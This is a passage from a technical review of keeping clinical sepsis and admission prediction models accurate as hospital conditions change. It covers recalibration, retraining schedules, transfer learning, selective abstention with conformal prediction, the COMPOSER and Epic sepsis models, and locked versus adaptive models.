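Refitting needs far more outcomes, and statisticians usually express the requirement as outcomes per coefficient. The third model that Vergouwe and colleagues studied, which predicts serious bacterial infection in children with fever, has 12 coefficients. About 11% of the children had an infection, so five infections per coefficient would require 545 children, and 20 would require 2,180. With too few outcomes, the new coefficients pick up chance patterns, and predictions become too extreme for later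 patients. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model on 278 men, they estimated a slope of 0.86 in new patients. When they used only the first 100 men, the estimate was 0.76.

Full retraining can also change the inputs or the type of model. It makes sense when a hospital has large amounts of labelled data or when the old model lacks an important input, such as a new laboratory test. The result is effectively a new model, which takes as much work to test as any other.

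### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

An obvious way to choose is to test each update separately against the original model. In the prostate example, all three updates were significantly better than the original, including the refit that made predictions too extreme. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a fixed sequence, called closed testing, that starts with the largest change:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
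2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept update. If it does not fit significantly better, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept-and-slope update. If it does not fit significantly better, use that update. If it does, use the refitted model.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the refitted model, allowing for its extra parameters. The sequence of tests keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to a chosen level, such as 5%, although the chance was slightly higher in simulations with few patients.

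For the prostate model, closed testing selected the intercept update. For the brain injury and fever models, with 822 and 2,019 new patients, it selected refitting, which raised the AUROC by only 0.01 for each model. Even trivial differences become statistically significant in a large enough sample, so the procedure can select a larger update than is useful to patients. In smaller samples of the fever data, it kept the original model 65% of the time, refitted everything 30% of the time, and rarely selected an update in between.

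Occasional bad choices do more harm when a model is updated repeatedly. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, simulated 24 quarterly updates of a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each update started from the previous one and used only the latest quarter's patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better.

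| Update each quarter | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting the model meant estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths per quarter, or one parameter for every four deaths. Closed testing made no update in half of the quarters but refitted the model in five, which was apparently enough to ruin its calibration. When each update also used data from the previous seven quarters, refitting reached a Brier score of 0.113 and a calibration slope of 0.76, about as good as updating only the intercept with one quarter's data.

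The simulation also updated the model sooner than any real transplant programme could. It used one quarter's patients to update the model and the next quarter's to test it, but a real programme has to wait a year to learn who survived, and conditions may have changed again by then.

Including older data makes a model's estimates steadier but slows its response to change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes this trade-off for a model of COVID-19 survival, whose developers chose to use data from the most recent 2,000 patients for each update.

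Elayan and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift occurring together. Their larger outside dataset differed from the local hospital's data in its mix of patients, how common the outcome was and the effect of one input. After an intercept update, the outside model's calibration slope had a median of 0.75, still far from the ideal of 1. Updating the slope as well brought the median to 0.99, but individual runs ranged from 0.74 to 1.29, so a hospital that updates once could still end up far from 1. A model built only on local data had a median slope of 0.73 and the worst AUROC. For hospitals that don't know what kind of shift they face, Elayan and colleagues suggest a compromise: training on both datasets while giving more weight to outside patients who resemble local ones. This approach had a median slope of 0.81 in the same scenario.

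For a hospital that collects a few dozen new outcomes at a time, an intercept update is the safer default. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* supports this. The model ranked patients about equally well in every setting, but its calibration varied, and recalibrating generally did no harm even where the model didn't need it. Recalibration methods usually fit one correction to the whole patient population, as Davis and colleagues point out, so a better average can hide worse predictions for some groups.

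### The second Epic Sepsis Model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each health system fine-tune the parameters on its own past patients. It also replaces logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, according to Epic, while more than 100 still used the first.

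In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed the second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it before switching it on. To compare the sites, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
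|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second version did better than the first at every site and threshold. When both versions caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. The second version still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

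These results don't show how much fine-tuning helped. Every site fine-tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues had no comparison without fine-tuning. The two versions also differ in type and design, so a better base model could explain the whole improvement. A silent test of the untuned model at the same four sites would separate the two effects.

Performance also still differed widely between sites after fine-tuning. A local update can't add warning signs that are missing from a patient's record, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where patients were also more likely to have complex illnesses.

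The thresholds could range from 14 to 37 even if the model were perfectly calibrated at every hospital. Where sepsis is easy to recognise, such a model gives most cases high scores, so a hospital can set a high threshold and still catch 60% of them. The threshold has to be lower where sepsis is hard to recognise, because many cases get middling scores.

Staff would still face a heavy burden of alerts. The last column of the table counts every score above the threshold, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. For sepsis within the next four hours, staff would face between 24 and 69 alerts per case. Over a whole hospital stay, they would face four to eight. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

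The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of the total. Alerts may also have affected which patients received the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which could make the model look more accurate than it was.

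### Starting from another hospital's model

An experiment on stored records can include the comparison that the Epic study lacks. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, used 216,536 intensive care stays from three databases: HiRID from one Swiss hospital, MIMIC-IV from one US hospital and eICU from many US hospitals. They treated one database as the source of a model and another as the hospital that wanted to use it, then varied the amount of labelled local data. They compared five strategies:

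- **Generalization:** use the source model unchanged.
- **Fine-tuning or retraining:** continue training the source model on local data.
- **Target training:** train a new model on local data alone.
- **Supervised domain adaptation:** train on labelled data from both places, and penalise the network when its internal representations of the two differ.
- **Fusion training:** pool both datasets and train one model without the penalty.

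The training objective for domain adaptation is

total loss = source loss + target loss + λ × alignment loss

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Unlike the test-time methods of the previous section, domain adaptation uses local labels, so a network that aligned the two hospitals by confusing sick patients with healthy ones would pay for it in the target loss.

The best strategy depended on how many labelled stays the local hospital had:

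| Labelled local stays | Best strategy across three types of neural network |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion training |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Supervised domain adaptation |
| 32,000 or more | Fusion training by AUROC, target training by precision and recall |

With no labelled local data, generalization is the only option. For convolutional networks, the type that generally performed best, retraining also gave the best results with the largest amounts of local data.

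Results from the Swiss hospital show why small hospitals shouldn't train a model from scratch. A convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV had an AUROC of 0.68 there without changes. A network trained only on 5% of the Swiss data, about 1,200 stays, scored 0.57. Training on all of the roughly 24,000 Swiss stays raised that to 0.75.

Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently performed worse. Tranchellini and colleagues use the term for updating only the network's final layers and freezing the earlier ones, whereas their retraining started from the source model's weights and updated all of them. They note that standard transfer methods assume the two hospitals differ only slightly. But at least 16 of 48 measurements showed medium or large differences between the Swiss and US databases. Values for one type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from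 0 to 10% in the others, possibly because laboratories report it differently. Frozen early layers keep processing such inputs as if they came from the old hospital, and the final layers may be unable to correct for this.

That explanation is plausible, but Tranchellini and colleagues didn't test it. They also gave the retrained networks stronger protection against overfitting than the fine-tuned ones, which could account for part of the gap. The result provides little evidence about Epic's model, because fine-tuning that model means adjusting a set of decision trees, which have no layers to freeze.

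The comparison also does not assess calibration. Its main measures, AUROC and a score based on precision and recall, depend only on how a model ranks patients, so a strategy could score best while predicting twice the true risk. Domain adaptation also has a practical obstacle because it needs the source hospital's patient records as well as its model.

Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a few hundred local cases would produce large gains, although their smallest local training set had about 1,200 stays. In *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) had usable records for only 453 intensive care patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, 144 of them with sepsis. A tree-based model trained on US patients had an AUROC of 0.86 at Ruijin. Continued training on the local records raised this to 0.93, but a model trained on the local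 records alone reached 0.92, so the US data added almost nothing.

This conflicts with the poor results of training from scratch on small amounts of Swiss data, which may be partly because the Shanghai task was easier. Nearly a third of the Shanghai patients had sepsis, and the comparison group contained only patients who never had it during their intensive care stay. The test set was also a fraction of a small dataset, so a difference of 0.01 means little. When Chen and colleagues ran the combined system on 67 new patients, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90, below the 0.94 it had achieved on stored records.

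### One model for several hospitals

If each hospital updates its own copy, a vendor ends up with many versions of one product, each of which needs its own monitoring. Alternatively, a single model can learn from one hospital after another, but training on a new hospital's data can overwrite what the model learned at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, using a neural network that predicts sepsis four hours ahead. They trained it in turn on intensive care patients from four US hospital systems, about 104,000 people in total. After the network was trained on the first system, 37% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. After ordinary transfer learning on the other three, that share had fallen to 31%. At the second system,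 the AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.90.

Amrollahi and colleagues' method, WUPERR, limits forgetting in two ways. When training at a new hospital, it discourages large changes to the weights it estimates mattered most at earlier hospitals, and it mixes in examples from those hospitals. To avoid sharing patient records, hospitals pass on only the outputs of the network's first layer, which stays frozen after the first hospital so that old and new examples remain comparable. After training at all four hospital systems, 39% of flagged patients at the first system had sepsis, slightly more than at the start, and the AUROC at the second system was still 0.93. The advantage held when the researchers changed the order of the hospitals.

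A hospital that will only use its own copy of the model can ignore how that copy performs elsewhere. Forgetting could still hurt the hospital if old conditions return. For example, a model updated only on summer patients may do badly the next winter, when seasonal infections come back. Amrollahi and colleagues tested WUPERR across a sequence of hospitals, not seasons, so whether it would help with seasonal changes is an open question.

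### How often to retrain

The most detailed recent evidence on timing comes from emergency departments in Western Australia, where models predict hospital admission rather than sepsis. The models use information from triage, the first assessment on arrival. Managers add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many beds they will need that day. The bed error is the average gap between that estimate and the actual number of admissions, so it mainly reflects calibration.

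Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of visits to Perth Children's Hospital, which admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department:

| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
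| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Retraining every two months or less often led to significantly larger bed errors. Without any retraining, the AUROC fell modestly, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while the bed error grew from 2.7 to 10.6. Less frequent retraining did not always lead to larger errors (as in the rows for three and six months), probably because some updates happened to fall soon after a change in conditions.

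A second study found less benefit from speed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to a hospital that treats both adults and children, then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. Without retraining, the bed error averaged 7.4. It was 4.0 with half-yearly retraining and 4.5 with quarterly retraining, and a formal comparison found no difference between the two. (The paper's abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

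The second model's retraining method may explain why retraining frequency mattered so little. Each update used all earlier visits, so a new quarter made up a small and shrinking share of the training data. Bed error kept rising over the six years even with retraining, and Williams and colleagues think recent changes carried too little weight. It is therefore hard to judge a retraining schedule without knowing how much old data goes into each update.

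Neither study tried updating only the intercept. This might have delivered much of the gain from full retraining, because calibration deteriorated much more than ranking in both studies, and simple recalibration is meant to correct that pattern.

The schedules can't be applied directly to sepsis, because sepsis cases accumulate more slowly than admissions. A hospital usually knows within a day whether it admitted a patient, and Perth Children's Hospital recorded more than 1,100 admissions from its emergency department in a typical month. In the Epic study, MetroHealth recorded about 150 sepsis cases a month, so it would need nearly eight months to collect as many outcomes as the children's hospital has for each monthly update.

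## Withholding a prediction and handing the case to a person

A hospital that has to wait months for enough sepsis outcomes still has patients to treat. Abstention lets it keep using a model on cases where the model is likely to be right and leave the rest to clinicians. A model should withhold an answer when there is no good reason to trust it, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives the example of lung scans that show signs of COVID-19. The training data of a model built on older scans included no such cases, but a doctor who receives one can order another test.

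A wrong answer can also stop people from looking further. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a record with many missing measurements can produce a low sepsis score, which may falsely reassure staff about a patient with no obvious symptoms. It cites an experiment in which people were better at catching a model's mistakes when the software flagged a case as unusual.

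### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

A selective classifier has two parts: a predictor *f* and a selector *g*. When g(x) = 1, the system outputs the prediction f(x), and when g(x) = 0, it abstains. Two quantities describe how well this works:

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

E stands for the average over all cases, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If a model is given 1,000 patient cases, makes predictions for 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The selector usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk.

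Chow's rule derives the threshold from costs. Suppose an error costs 1, deferring costs *c*, and the model's most probable answer is right with probability *p*. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer when

1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral carries a penalty of 0.2, the model answers only when its top probability is at least 0.8. At 0.9, the average penalty for answering is 0.1, half the penalty for deferring. At 0.7, it is 0.3, so the model defers. With only two possible answers, the top probability never falls below 0.5, so the model never needs to defer if the deferral penalty is 0.5 or more.

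In sepsis prediction, a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss has a loss of 5, a false alarm has a loss of 1, deferral still has a loss of 0.2, and *r* is the patient's risk of sepsis. The expected loss is 5*r* for predicting "no sepsis" and 1 − *r* for predicting "sepsis", so deferring has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between 4% and 80%. A patient with a 10% risk should therefore go to a clinician, even though "no sepsis" would be right nine times out of ten. The 0.2 has to cover both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes, so it depends on how busy and how accurate reviewers are.

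### How shift defeats the rule

Chow's rule works only if *p* is the true probability of being right. Suppose a model moves to a new hospital and gives a group of cases a score of 0.95, but gets only 60% of them right. All of these cases pass the threshold of 0.8. The score implies an average loss of 0.05 per answer, but the actual loss is 0.40, twice the loss from deferring. Test-time adaptation can push even more cases past the threshold, because methods such as Tent can raise a model's confidence on inputs that belong to none of its classes.

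Recalibrating on local outcomes would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.60, and the model would defer. However, this requires local outcome data, and it treats all cases with the same score alike. Suppose half of the cases resemble the training data and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half come from a new scanner and it gets 25% right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so the recalibrated model defers every case, including the half it could have answered safely. A better selector would distinguish the two halves and defer only the cases from the new scanner.

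Liang, Peng and Sun point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) that most earlier methods for selective classification were designed for data that does not shift. Newer methods are meant to make abstention work when the data does shift.

### Better scores for deciding when to answer

One approach is to measure how unfamiliar an input is, for example by its distance from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. This can catch cases from the new scanner even when the model is confident about them. But the model may still get an unfamiliar case right or a familiar one wrong.

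Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, address this by comparing the model's right and wrong predictions. Their ideal score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where *p_c(x)* measures how common inputs like *x* are among the cases the model gets right, and *p_w(x)* how common they are among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other score lets through fewer wrong predictions for the same share of right predictions withheld.

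Bayes' rule connects this score to Chow's:

odds of being right on x = s(x) × (share of all cases right / share wrong)

A threshold of 0.8 requires odds of at least 4. If the model is right on 80% of all cases, the last factor is 4, so the model should answer when s(x) is at least 1. If shift lowers its overall accuracy to 60%, the factor falls to 1.5, and s(x) has to reach about 2.7. The cut-off therefore has to change after a shift even if the score is perfect, and finding the new one requires an estimate of accuracy in the new environment.

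Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it. Their Δ-KNN score compares an input's distance to training examples that the model classified correctly with its distance to those it got wrong. They also tested the margin between the model's two highest raw outputs, which Liang and colleagues had proposed as a score. The table gives the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The image columns show results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on a mix of shifted images and ordinary photographs. The last column shows results for a small language model on shifted Amazon reviews.

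| Score | Condition for the best possible ranking | Sketches | Corrupted images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Model is calibrated | 12.3% | 15.1% | 13.9% |
| Margin | Calibrated, with nearly all probability on two classes | 6.8% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Distance to training examples | None proved | 14.1% | 16.7% | 21.3% |
| Δ-KNN | Very many examples of right and wrong predictions | 7.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
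| Δ-KNN plus margin | Conditions for both, plus one on how they combine | 6.1% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Distance alone did worse than ordinary confidence in all three tests, so unfamiliarity by itself predicts error poorly. Combining Δ-KNN with the margin halved the average risk on sketches but barely reduced it on reviews.

A new environment can break each of these conditions. Calibration often fails under shift, as it did with the sepsis models. The likelihood ratio in principle covers shifted inputs, because *p_c* and *p_w* include every case the model will meet, but Heng and Soh estimate it from training examples, which may include none of the errors that a new scanner causes. Labelled local cases could supply those errors, and the method may not need many. On ordinary photographs, using only 0.1% of the labelled examples, roughly one per class, raised the combined score's average risk from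 4.0% to 4.8%. That test did not involve a new environment, so it only weakly supports building the score from a few local cases.

### Abstaining when the predicted risk is unreliable

Clinicians often need a risk estimate more than a yes or no. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing that the risk is 30% might change the patient's care. A selector that accepts only near-certain cases would withhold this estimate even if it were accurate.

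Fisch and colleagues instead train the selector so that the predicted risks are calibrated among the patients it accepts. Suppose a model's predicted risks are correct for scans from one type of machine and 20 percentage points too low for scans from another. If the selector accepts only scans from the first type of machine, the remaining predictions are calibrated, including some at 5% and some at 60%.

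Before the model reaches its new environment, the selector has to learn which cases are unreliable, so Fisch and colleagues simulate shifts. For photographs, they distort the training images. For lung scans, they repeatedly change the weight given to each of 33 hospitals in the data. They then train the selector on these shifts, using the model's confidence and several measures of how unfamiliar each case is as inputs.

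In a test on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had supplied no training data, the method reduced calibration error more than selecting by confidence or by unfamiliarity alone. Across the image and lung cancer tests, it typically reduced the error by 18% to 25% compared with these simpler selectors. The results on lung scans varied more, because there was less data and reweighting hospitals is a fairly weak way to simulate a new one. The method relies on real shifts resembling the simulated ones, which Fisch and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed. For example, a change in what a blood test means would not resemble a change in the mix of hospitals.

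### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the truth. For a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. High scores mean that the model was badly wrong.
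3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with a 20% risk of sepsis, the set contains only "no sepsis". For a patient with a 40% risk, it contains both outcomes, and the system can abstain.

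The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated.

But a system can meet the guarantee and still be of little use. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports sets that contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both outcomes. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors came from the other 27.3%. If exactly 10% of all sets were wrong, about 37% of the sets with one outcome were wrong. The 90% guarantee covers all cases together and doesn't limit the selective risk on the cases the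 model answers.

A new hospital breaks exchangeability. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on models that predict death in hospital. It set thresholds at some sites and tested them at others, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units within another hospital. Each test split patients into two groups by whether their records contained a particular measurement. When both groups shared one threshold, the group further from the 90% target missed it by 3 to 4 percentage points on average between hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points between care units.

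Giving each group its own threshold reduced the gap by a median of 1.9 points. This corrects for lasting differences between the groups, but it can't prevent a group's errors from changing at a new site. When You and colleagues examined the 82 hospitals individually, the improvement shrank for all three types of model and turned into a loss for one. This is partly because pooling lets a result above target at one hospital cancel a result below target at another. A hospital therefore can't assume that a figure of 90% across many sites applies to its own patients.

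Some versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as old ones. One version gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This works under covariate shift if the weights are accurate, but not under concept shift. Another adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, so the system has to wait for outcomes, which abstention was supposed to avoid.

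The choice of inputs also affects how reliably a model estimates its uncertainty. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted deaths among 936 sepsis patients from four studies, holding out one study at a time for testing. Models that used thousands of individual genes generally ranked patients by risk best, but models that used 50 summary measures of gene activity gave more reliable estimates of uncertainty in the held-out study. A hospital that plans to defer uncertain cases might reasonably prefer a model with more reliable uncertainty estimates, even if it ranks patients less accurately.

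### A guarantee for unfamiliar cases

Kalai and Kanade prove a guarantee that holds even when some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Their algorithm takes labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled cases from the new environment. It trains a classifier, then considers every rule in a chosen class that also fits the training labels perfectly. Any of these rules could be the true one, so the algorithm chooses the pattern of abstentions with the lowest worst-case loss across them. Abstaining wherever the rules disagree would be simpler, but could mean abstaining on every case even when the environment hasn't changed.

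With *n* training cases and *n* new ones, the expected cost per case is at most

c × D + 2d log₂(3n) / n

Here *c* is the penalty for abstaining, *d* measures how complex the class of rules is, and *D* is the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 10% of new cases fall in a region the training data missed and the rest are distributed as before, so *D* = 0.1. With *c* = 0.2, *d* = 10 and *n* = 10,000, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The first term is the average penalty per new case for abstaining on exactly the unfamiliar 10%, although the algorithm doesn't know in advance where that region is.

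The guarantee holds even when the mix of patients changes, which would break exchangeability. But it requires the true rule to belong to the chosen class, the training labels to contain no errors, and the same rule to hold in both environments. Sepsis labels fail the second requirement because they change with the definition of sepsis. Concept shift violates the third. If the meaning of a troponin result changed but the mix of inputs did not, *D* would be 0, and the formula would give a low loss while the model gave wrong answers. The algorithm also depends on finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which is computationally infeasible for many simple classes.

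### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Shashikumar and colleagues built, applies abstention to hospital records. They developed and tested it on data from the University of California San Diego and Emory University, covering 515,720 patients according to the abstract (the methods section calls them encounters). The model makes a prediction every hour:

1. It takes 40 clinical variables and gives less weight to older measurements.
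2. A neural network compresses them into a short list of numbers.
3. The model compares this list with two reference sets from its training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without.
4. If the case is unlike both sets, the model labels it "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates a risk score.

The comparison uses conformal prediction to test whether a case is familiar, rather than to produce a set of answers. For each reference set, the model calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If this share is 5% or less for both sets (for example, 50 or fewer in a set of 1,000), the model rejects the case.

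Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference examples partly by how many measurements were missing and how well the model predicted them, with more emphasis on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms. This probably explains why the model rejected far more than 5% of cases, and why it rejected non-septic ones about twice as often:

| Setting | Non-septic hours marked indeterminate | Septic hours marked indeterminate |
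|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

A patient usually gets many hourly predictions, so withholding one seldom leaves a case of sepsis with no prediction at all. In the median group of patients, the model withheld every relevant hourly prediction for only 1.1% of those with sepsis.

At the hospital that supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 85.5% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in intensive care, and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that would mean about one false alarm an hour instead of six. However, the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both measures counted the same alarms, correct alarms would also have fallen by over 80%. But COMPOSER flagged 91% of septic patients at least once, so the two measures probably count alarms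 differently. The two networks also differed in how they handled old measurements, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction in false alarms came from abstaining.

At the hospital that supplied the training data, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's sepsis model in intensive care but only 6% fewer in the emergency department. In that department, 36% of Epic's alarms were correct, compared with 21% of COMPOSER's.

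Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that, for example, a nurse might get a prompt to order more tests. Without such a response, the model abstains but doesn't defer, because nobody receives the case.

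### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when UC San Diego Health switched on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the previous 23 months with 1,152 from the following five months. They used a statistical model and the earlier data to estimate what mortality would have been without the alerts, allowing for factors such as age, illness severity, season and COVID-19.

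Observed mortality was 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of about 22 additional survivors. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%. Together, nurses received an average of 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

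The evidence that COMPOSER saved lives is suggestive but not strong. Mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before the alerts. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues didn't randomise patients and had no comparison department over the same months. They also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

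The study provides even less evidence about abstention. It included no version of COMPOSER that answered every case, and the article gives no outcomes for patients marked indeterminate. Boussina and colleagues describe a system in which a nurse saw an alert only when the score passed a threshold, so an indeterminate case would have looked the same on the screen as a low-risk one. Any benefit from abstaining would have come from fewer false alarms, not from a clinician looking more closely at unfamiliar patients.

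A later version passes some cases to another model rather than to a person. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), scores above 0.75 still trigger immediate alerts. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

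In a six-week trial on live data from 754 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at 70.8%. Staff never saw the alerts, so the trial couldn't affect the care they gave. The scoring rules also seem generous. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so some unnecessary alerts may not have counted at all.

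The new step also covers only uncertain scores. COMPOSER still tests for unfamiliar cases and rejects them before scoring, so a patient unlike anyone in the training data cannot reach the new step unless a later hour's record passes that test.

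## Keeping the model fixed and testing every change

Shashikumar and colleagues ran COMPOSER's new language-model step on live data for six weeks without showing staff its alerts. A hospital that keeps its model fixed requires a test like this before every change takes effect. Between changes the model is "locked", so the same input always produces the same output. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* (2019) describes two early locked products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, one for diabetic eye disease and one for signs of stroke. Their manufacturers could retrain them periodically but had to verify and validate each new version manually.

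### The case for a locked model

When a model is locked, staff use the same version that was tested. An adaptive model may have updated itself many times since its last test, and after long runs, several of the test-time methods described earlier performed worse than a model that never adapted.

Errors are also easier to trace in a locked model. If it misses a case of sepsis, an analyst can enter the same record again, get the same score and work out which inputs kept it low. With an adaptive model, the analyst needs the exact weights from that hour and then has to explain how they came about. An interviewee in *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* says that approved medical models are "cemented" for this reason. If an algorithm keeps changing itself without human intervention, nobody can check what is happening or why its answer changed. Storing every version solves part of this problem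 by letting analysts rerun any of them, but the hospital still doesn't know whether a version was good enough to use.

People also get used to a model. A nurse who has worked with the same alerts for a year may know that they overstate the risk for patients just out of surgery, and can allow for it. An update can remove errors she knows about and introduce new ones. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, list user acceptance, policy and validation among the possible concerns about models that learn continuously.

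But locking a model fixes only its weights. Its performance can still get worse, as happened with the admissions model at Perth Children's Hospital. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* quotes Babic and coauthors on whether a regulator should authorise only the version it evaluated or also an algorithm that can adapt to new conditions. Authorising adaptive systems may expose patients to risks that develop after approval, while allowing only locked ones strongly limits the benefits. Locking makes a regulator's work easier because there is only one version to evaluate. Whether locking suits patients depends on how quickly the model's performance gets worse and how often an unchecked update would do more harm than leaving the model alone.

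### Repeating the test at each hospital

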